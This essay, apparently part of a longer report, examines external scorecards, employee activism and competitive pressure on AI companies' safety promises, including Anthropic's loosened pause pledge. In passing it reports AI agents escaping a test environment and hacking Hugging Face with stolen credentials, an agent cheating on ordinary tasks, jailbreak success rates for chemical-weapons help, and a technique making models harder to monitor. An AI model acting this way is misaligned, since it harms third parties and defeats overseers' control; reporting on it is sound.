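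The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, had reports on 78 models by early December 2026. In its tests, a single attempt to get forbidden help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini also cheated in 8 percent of the ordinary tasks it carried out as an agent, compared with 0.8 percent for Astra.

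Such tests catch weaknesses that a well-written policy can hide. They don't show whether a company would delay a release or punish an employee who objected to one, so they complement the institute's index but can't replace it. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that developers already use.

### Can the grades be trusted?

The institute picks the reviewers, and it has long campaigned for drastic action on catastrophic AI risk. Tegmark invited the first panel himself. The 2026 panel included Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment on the web page for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios noted that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute says it chose people without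 conflicts of interest, but reviewers with no stake in an AI company can still have strong views about the industry.

The reviewers' views affect the letter grades more than the ranking, because a strict reviewer who lowers every company's grade equally leaves the order unchanged. Reviewers who think no company should be building such systems will give every company a low grade for existential safety. A more lenient panel might have given Anthropic a B instead of a C+, but it would be less likely to rank Mistral above Anthropic. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

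The choice of indicators is easier to criticise. Two of the ten under information sharing reward companies for cooperating with the institute itself, by answering its survey and by endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute had recruited signatories for the statement, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. With equal weights, the two indicators make up only a thirtieth of the overall score, too little to distort the ranking, but any company with a bad grade can easily complain about them.

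#### Documents and conduct

Companies decide what to disclose, and the institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose so little about this.

Reviewers consider companies' conduct when they can see it. They judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. They gave xAI a failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

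Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that Anthropic, which topped the ranking, was also facing questions about its technology's possible role in a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. Reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements" but still gave it a B- for current harms, the best grade in that domain.

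That grade can be defended, since military use was one of nine indicators, Anthropic did well on the benchmarks, and it had given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use. But readers can't learn any of this from a B-. Combining a benchmark score and a possible role in mass civilian deaths into one letter hides what most readers would want to know.

#### Mistral's complaint

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. It publishes its model weights, so businesses that download them can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that openness is a safeguard, because the alternative is a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

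The complaint is partly right. One indicator is whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. Reviewers of earlier editions also criticised Meta for releasing weights. A benchmark run on Mistral's bare model doesn't measure any controls that a business adds later.

But this explains only a small part of Mistral's score. It also failed on risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral had promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 and never published one. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have also released open-weight models, but both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

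The lower grades may also reflect a real difference in risk. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in tests of how AI agents behave. Businesses that use a model with public weights and weak safeguards can add their own safeguards, but careless ones may not.

### Do companies respond to bad grades?

The best evidence comes from environmental ratings. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel's 2010 paper *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* studied several hundred companies' environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. KLD had recently expanded its coverage, so the researchers could compare newly rated companies with unrated ones. Companies with poor ratings improved their environmental performance more than those with better ratings or none. The response was strongest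 where improvement was cheap and where companies had more to gain from it, as in heavily regulated industries.

A poor KLD rating could put off investors, whereas a D from the Future of Life Institute is mostly just embarrassing. AI companies can therefore be expected to respond more weakly, and mostly on the indicators that take the least effort to improve. The results of the four editions roughly fit this expectation.

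In the July 2025 edition, the institute listed ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". It told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By December Anthropic had promised to publish its policy, and by July 2026 it had done so. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details, and xAI had published nothing.

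That is one success and two partial successes out of four. The institute can't claim all the credit, because California's law on frontier developers also protects whistleblowers. Published policies can still be weak. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate complaints and check that the system works. A company can quickly raise its transparency grade by putting a document online without making employees who report problems any better off.

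Companies cut back on more expensive practices. In July 2025 reviewers praised Anthropic for running the only trial with human participants to measure how much a flagship model could help someone make a biological weapon. The December 2025 edition noted that Anthropic's latest round of testing had no such trial, and in July 2026 reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship model they assessed. Reviewers had also praised Anthropic for not training on its users' data, but by December 2025 it had started training on that data by default. While the institute was grading them, all four leading companies also weakened their pause pledges.

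Tegmark is more optimistic. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited the number of companies taking part. In December 2025 he had given Kulp a more specific example, Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy.

A modest form of the claim is plausible. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, and someone at each participating company has to find out the answers, probably by asking colleagues in the legal and policy teams. If the company has no whistleblowing policy, the question alone may start a discussion. Participation is weak evidence of anything beyond that, since answering counts towards the grade. Between the last two editions, the number of companies rose but the number of respondents stayed at five. Tegmark may well have heard about discussions that outsiders haven't, but he is promoting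 his own project, and no company appears to have said publicly that it changed a policy because of its grade.

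## Employees who press their own company

Employees can see far more of what an AI company does than the outsiders who grade it on scorecards, and the company can't easily do without them. Employees have therefore won some of the clearest concessions any AI company has made, though some have also lost their jobs.

### What staff have that outsiders lack

An employee who helped run a safety test knows whether the published report left out an alarming result. A developer's own researchers are at the company every day, unlike Nike's inspectors, who came on announced dates.

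Those researchers are also hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board agreed to reinstate him within five days. No boycott or protest has moved an AI company as far or as quickly. But the employees wanted to bring back a chief executive rather than restrain one, and many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that the crisis had put in doubt.

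Journalists and legislators tend to believe insiders, too. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The resignation letter he posted on X drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that members of Congress responded by calling for new rules. PauseAI had been giving similar warnings since 2023 to crowds of at most 300 people.

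Employees have more to lose than boycotters do. Much of their pay comes in shares, which may lose value if a release is delayed. They have signed confidentiality agreements, which usually cover the documents that would prove a complaint. The company can also fire them. Google fired dozens of people in April 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### Leaving and speaking up

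In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers pay more attention to a complaint when they think the person complaining might leave. But the people who care most about quality often leave first, and the organisation then loses its best critics. In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to press for change.

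In March 2026, protesters in robot masks urged OpenAI's employees to quit. If only the most worried researchers had quit, OpenAI would have been left with the employees least likely to object to its next release. A hundred resignations on one day would have more effect, because losing that many employees at once would hurt the company.

Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't always get people away from the problem. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town with bad public schools. A researcher who thinks their employer might cause a catastrophe is in the same position. Resigning won't protect them from it, so they have good reason to keep arguing after they leave, as Coxon did.

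### Google's weapons pledge, 2018 to 2025

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By April 2018 about 4,000 employees had signed a letter of protest to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Castelino (2018) in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. They asked him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes their warning that the work would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", which implied that they might leave.

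The signatories also answered the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were doing the same work. According to Common Dreams (2018), they argued that this made the contract no less risky for Google, because its history, its reach into users' lives and its motto "Don't Be Evil" set it apart. They argued that Google had more to lose than its rivals, but didn't claim that the rivals would follow its example.

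About a dozen employees then resigned. *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (Gizmodo, 2018) quotes one who was "less and less impressed" with how the company was treating people's concerns. They left when protest inside the company seemed to be failing, while thousands of signatories stayed to keep up the pressure. At the start of June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. On 7 June, Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

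The employees didn't get everything they wanted. Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and Pichai wrote that the company would continue working with the military "in many other areas", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Won’t Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons*. Google had always described its work on Maven as non-offensive, so it isn't clear that the new principles would have forbidden it.

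Google also gave up little revenue by dropping Maven. The Intercept reported internal emails in which Google staff expected the work to bring in $15 million at first and perhaps $250 million a year eventually, while Google's parent company was earning more than $100 billion a year. A better test came that October, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. If it couldn't have won the whole contract anyway, it gave up less by withdrawing than the contract's value suggests.

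The pledge lasted six years and eight months, until Google deleted the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" in February 2025 (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The replacement promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", and outsiders could not easily tell if Google broke that promise. *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) reports that James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis explained the change by saying the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, a reason that would justify changing almost any promise. They also argued that democracies should lead in AI, which is at least an argument for working with the armed forces.

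By then employees were finding it harder to get their companies to listen. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, and TIME reported that three months later they had received no meaningful response.

In May 2026 the US government named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified military networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to stop the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch and drawing up a framework that nobody evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. After Google signed, Turner writes, Hassabis insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't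 changed". That could be literally true, since the passage on weapons had already been removed.

Turner left, and so did others. A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and the research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google has shown no sign of reconsidering. The 2018 resignations accompanied a petition with thousands of names, whereas in 2026 people seem to have left one at a time, which the company could absorb.

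### The right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. It barred them indefinitely from criticizing the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed.

Kelsey Piper revealed the practice in Vox that month. If someone refused to sign, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. It could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could turn their equity into cash. For many people, this equity was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 and refused to sign, expected to lose about $1.7 million, which he put at 85 percent of his family's net worth.

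Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known scientists, endorsed the letter.

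#### Why whistleblower law didn't help

The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer at an aircraft maker can report a breach of a safety rule, but in June 2024 no American law required an AI developer to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. An employee who revealed that their company had skipped the test would have exposed no illegal activity, and the company could have dismissed them for breaking their confidentiality agreement.

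Even where whistleblower law applies, it mostly protects reports to the authorities, not to the public. In July 2024 whistleblowers used securities law to challenge OpenAI, asking the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. But that complaint was about the contracts and would not have protected someone who thought a model was dangerous.

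#### The four principles

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away money that people have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let people raise concerns in public or with any of those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
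4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Companies have adopted the first principle in part, half of the second, and very little of the others.

| Principle | Who has adopted it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI's 2024 release of former staff; a commitment in Anthropic's 2024 safety framework |
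| Anonymous channel | OpenAI and Anthropic in part | Internal reporting channels and published policies |
| Open criticism | No company formally | Some OpenAI staff have criticised its leaders in public and kept their jobs |
| Protection for disclosing secrets | No known company | None |

OpenAI's change on the first principle came about two weeks before the letter, so Piper's reporting and the former employees who talked to her deserve the credit. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. One of its founders said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them, and in October the company promised in its safety framework not to impose any that would stop people from raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind and xAI don't appear to have made the same promise publicly. Meta has enforced such an agreement.

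On the second principle, OpenAI's board announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024, also before the letter, and the company published its policy on raising concerns that autumn. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its framework anonymously and published its whistleblowing policy in 2026. These channels lead to people inside the company. The signatories wanted one that also reached a regulator and an independent body with technical expertise, so that a manager who disliked a complaint could not block it. No developer appears to have set up a channel that does this.

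A company can say that it welcomes criticism at no cost, so the third principle is best judged by what happens to critics.

The fourth demand was bound to be the hardest to win, because it let the employee decide when other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed. A company could still object that managers will stop telling things to safety researchers who might publish them, and that those researchers will then be less able to make the next model safer. This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to companies that have built a channel employees trust, and the signatories' complaint was that no company had.

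### The super PAC dispute at OpenAI

The employees who objected to Leading the Future in 2026 had an easier demand. The super PAC, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund, was campaigning against candidates who wanted strict rules for AI. It spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's safety law for large AI developers, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). OpenAI's safety researchers could see the company's second most prominent executive helping to defeat a politician who wanted to make AI safety a legal requirement.

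In May employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of a statement on 1 June. OpenAI published the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the same day, saying that "no outside political group" spoke for it, that it had not donated to any super PAC and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations.

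Some employees were pleased. One researcher, Shantanu Jain, pointed out that staff could now show the post to people in Congress. But the statement gave no account of how close OpenAI and the group had been. Transformer found that it left out Lehane's role in advising on the group's creation. The head of a sister organisation had also described OpenAI in a text message as one of his four funders, which both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied.

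Ten days later, the employees got something more valuable. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give it another $25 million in 2026, but Brockman told staff in an internal message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He also said he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The public learned of this only on 30 September (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

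Brockman's own message is good evidence that employees influenced his decision, since he mentioned the effect on his colleagues and was not writing for the public. But the second donation was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Leading the Future had expected it by the end of March. Brockman may have been hesitating before the confrontation, or he may have been hearing complaints for longer than anyone has reported. The group was also becoming unpopular outside OpenAI. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, writes that the public had turned against AI and data centres, and that the super PAC was becoming an embarrassment to the companies linked with it.

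The employees' most striking protest can't have caused Brockman to stop, because he had already told staff he was stopping before it became news. In July WIRED revealed that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports tighter rules. Nearly all of the money came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe.

OpenAI gave up little in all this. It kept its president and its lobbyists, and Leading the Future still had plenty of money from other donors. OpenAI's change of position on an Illinois bill may have mattered more. Employees had objected to the company's support for the bill, which would have shielded AI developers from liability. Within weeks OpenAI dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Staff pressure probably helped, but OpenAI has not said why it switched.

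In July, Sneha Revanur of the campaign group Encode told Fearn that the donations suggested OpenAI's employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders", which she saw as a healthy sign.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the company's worst known safety incident. In July OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents had got out of their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

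OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it had fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

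The researchers explained each dismissal separately. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's written reasoning and spot any harmful plans in it. He believed he had senior support, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

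Wang, whose case was unrelated to outside groups, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but by her account the department never did. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one and reported it within minutes.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article in September about a technique that made one of OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

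#### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not said which policies the three employees violated, what information they shared or with whom, or whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs.

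A company can have decent reasons for this silence. Describing the breach might reveal the secret, and employers rarely discuss individual dismissals in public. The researchers also have an obvious interest in making their conduct sound innocent, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

OpenAI calls the policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that nobody had run such an investigation before and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". OpenAI could settle this disagreement without revealing any secrets by publishing its rules on working with outside evaluators as they stood in August. If the rules were clear, its case would look much stronger.

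Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Even if she is wrong about OpenAI's motives, employees may become more cautious. An engineer who doesn't know exactly which rule a colleague broke can't be sure of not breaking it too, and may avoid talking to METR at all. OpenAI would then lose much of the benefit of inviting METR in.

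Korbak and colleagues end the letter by asking OpenAI to keep its September promise to give outside auditors ongoing access inside the company, not to build models that are harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such guidance would take a few pages of policy and would have been useful to Korbak and Balesni in September.

Neither the right-to-warn principles nor the newer laws clearly cover Korbak's disclosures to METR, an investigator that OpenAI had hired. The fourth principle concerns public disclosures, and these were private. California's law now protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, but only if they report it to officials or to certain people inside the company, which excludes METR. The third principle comes closest because it includes raising concerns with an independent organisation, but no company has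 formally adopted it.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Cost of the demand | Staff involved | Were leaders divided? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Low at the time | About 4,000 | Yes | Contract lapsed; pledge lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Very low | A few, mostly former staff | Altman disowned the practice | Won |
| Protection for disclosing secrets, 2024 | High | 13 | No sign of it | Not adopted |
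| Leading the Future, 2026 | Low | Unknown | Yes | Public statement; second donation withheld |
| Google's Pentagon agreement, 2026 | High | Unknown | To some extent | Lost |

How much the company stood to lose explains most of this, as it did for boycotts. OpenAI said it had never used its power to cancel vested equity, so it lost almost nothing by giving that power up. Google could have lost far more than one contract by refusing the Pentagon in 2026, because the Trump administration had just shown with Anthropic what it would do to a company that refused.

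The number of employees involved matters less than one might expect. A handful of former staff and a good journalist ended OpenAI's exit agreements, while nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind got no real answer. Numbers probably matter most when employees demand a major concession. The only such demand they have clearly won was Altman's return in 2023, when they had the support of about nine-tenths of the workforce and a rival employer ready to hire them all. No safety campaign has had nearly that much leverage. *Pacing the Frontier* had 394 signatories from OpenAI, but they were asking the government to act and weren't threatening to leave.

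Employees benefit when leaders are divided, because an executive who agrees with them can argue for them in meetings they don't attend. In 2018 the New York Times reported that DeepMind's executives completely opposed military and surveillance work. In 2026 Lehane told reporters that he disliked some of Leading the Future's tactics, which made it awkward for the company to defend them to its researchers. But sympathetic leaders are not enough. Jeff Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to Turner, but Google still made its deal. Balesni said he had been coordinating his work with board members and senior executives, but he lost his job anyway.

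These cases may understate employees' influence, because journalists hear about petitions and dismissals but not about the researcher who privately persuades a manager to run another test. That kind of success leaves no record and may be the most common. The cases may also overstate employees' influence, because outsiders don't hear from those who decide that pressing the company isn't worth the risk.

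A demand that staff have won can also become more expensive for the company to honor. When Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, thousands of its engineers were angry, and military AI was a small business, so the company gave up little revenue. By 2025 the business was much larger and the engineers were quieter. Keeping the pledge would have meant giving up much more revenue and would have taken another campaign, but none on the scale of 2018 took place.

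## Whether a promise survives competition

Google kept its weapons pledge only while doing so required little sacrifice. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute expects AI companies to abandon any promise that requires a large one. He told Krishan that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race", because competitors would overtake anyone who stopped. If he is right, a promise of restraint that a campaign wins from one developer will last only until keeping it starts to harm that developer.

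### The argument that it does not

The argument has four steps, and each is open to an objection.

1. *Keeping the promise costs the company speed or revenue.* A pause or a refused contract does, but many promises are cheap. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying stricter safeguards against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, as its own policy required. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost.
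2. *Rivals can take what the company gives up.* They can if they are close behind. A developer with a six-month lead can spend two months on extra testing and still release first. Business can also move the other way, as it did when ChatGPT users left for Anthropic over OpenAI's Pentagon deal.
3. *The penalty for breaking the promise is smaller than the gain.* Fines and bad headlines usually are. But a developer that breaks its word may also lose researchers who joined because of it. A company that presents itself as the careful one has more of them to lose.
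4. *So the company will drop the promise or go under.* This follows only if the company has no money to spare. A clothing factory with thin margins can't pay for scruples that its competitors lack. Several frontier developers have run at a loss for years with their investors' support, so one of them could lose a contract or a few months' lead and survive. It would need leaders who wanted to keep the promise and investors who let them.

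The argument is therefore strongest against a promise that is expensive to keep and made by a company with close rivals, especially if outsiders would struggle to notice a breach. Pause pledges fit this description almost exactly.

### A game between two companies

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how large the penalty for breaking a promise has to be. Two developers have made the same safety promise, and each decides whether to keep it without knowing what the other will do. If both keep it, each gets 3. If both break it, each gets 2, because neither gains on the other and both run more risk. If only one breaks it, that company gets 4 and the other gets 0. Any company that breaks the promise also loses r, a reputational penalty. One company's payoffs are then as follows, and its rival's mirror them.

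| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3 | 0 |
| Break | 4 − r | 2 − r |

When the rival keeps the promise, keeping it too is better if 3 > 4 − r, which means r > 1. When the rival breaks it, keeping it is better only if 0 > 2 − r, which means r > 2. The penalty therefore decides what kind of game the companies are playing:

- If r is below 1, each company does better by breaking the promise whatever its rival does. Both break it and get 2 − r, although both would have got 3 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
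- If r is between 1 and 2, each company does best by doing what the other does. This is an assurance game. Both will keep the promise if each expects the other to, and both will break it if each expects the other to.
- If r is above 2, keeping the promise is best regardless of the rival.

In an assurance game, a company has to decide how far it trusts its rival. Let q be the probability that the rival keeps the promise. Keeping it then brings 3q on average. Breaking it brings q(4 − r) + (1 − q)(2 − r), which simplifies to 2 − r + 2q. So the company should keep the promise when

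q > 2 − r

With a penalty of 1.2, a company will keep its promise only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too, but a penalty of 1.8 lowers that threshold to a little over 20 percent. A campaign too weak to make one company keep its promise may therefore succeed if the companies can also monitor each other.

The game assumes that the penalty for breaking the promise is the same whether or not the rival has broken it too, which is probably too optimistic. Journalists can single out one company that breaks its word, but if four do, the story is about the industry and each company gets a quarter of the blame. If the penalty disappears once both companies have broken the promise, a company whose rival has broken it gets 0 from keeping it and 2 from breaking it, so it breaks it too, however heavily the public would have punished it for going first. In that case, no penalty can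 make keeping the promise the best choice whatever the rival does, and campaigners can achieve at most an assurance game.

The game is also too pessimistic because it has only one round. Suppose the companies play repeatedly, and each keeps the promise until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later round. A company that breaks the promise first gets 4 − r once and 2 − r in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, it should keep the promise when δ > (1 − r)/2. With no penalty, δ has to exceed one half, which is not very demanding. But this only works if there are later rounds. Many people at these companies expect that AI able to automate AI research could decide the race, and a company that expects this has little reason to care about the rounds after it.

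### How far ahead a company is

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman replace the yes-or-no choice with a sliding scale in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

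The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards each other. When e is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's best choice is

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, and s can't go above 1. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4.

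In this model, a developer that sincerely believes its competitors are reckless has high enmity, because it thinks their winning would be very bad, and that gives it a reason to take less care. It may then act much like a company that only wants money.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they all cooperated but each is tempted not to, and look for ways to change the payoffs. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more from joint restraint, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cheating alone, and suffer more if everybody cheats.

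Each of these changes a number in the two-company game. For example, customers who switch to the more careful company raise its payoff for keeping the promise alone. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1, the penalty only has to exceed 1, rather than 2, to make keeping the promise the best choice whatever the other company does. Users who left ChatGPT for Claude in protest made a small change of this kind.

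The two papers seem to disagree about information because they mean different kinds of it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, whereas Askell and her co-authors want companies to be more open. A company is more tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close behind, and less tempted when it knows the rival is keeping its promises. AI companies know too much about their rivals' capabilities and too little about whether those rivals keep their promises, since anyone can try a rival's latest model but nobody outside can see which safety tests the rival skipped.

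### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Four leading developers made pause pledges and have since loosened them. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because the company keeps old versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, online.

When Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it also refused to let competitors' behaviour affect how it classified a model's danger. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

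Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how the exceptions then grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

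A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor reaches a dangerous capability level without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. The main text still commits the company to pausing training if a new model is as capable as one that needs stronger security than the company has in place.

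Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3, took effect on 24 February and removed the general promise. Anthropic now lists what it thinks every developer should do, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development in only two situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
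- Its rivals are all careful. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. To count as "highly capable", a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

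| Version | When Anthropic promises to pause | If rivals are careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Whenever safety falls behind capability | Still pauses, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | When it can't provide the safeguards a model requires | May lower the safeguards, but must say how high the risk is |
| 3.0 onwards (2026) | When it clearly leads, or all capable rivals are careful | No promise to pause unless it clearly leads |

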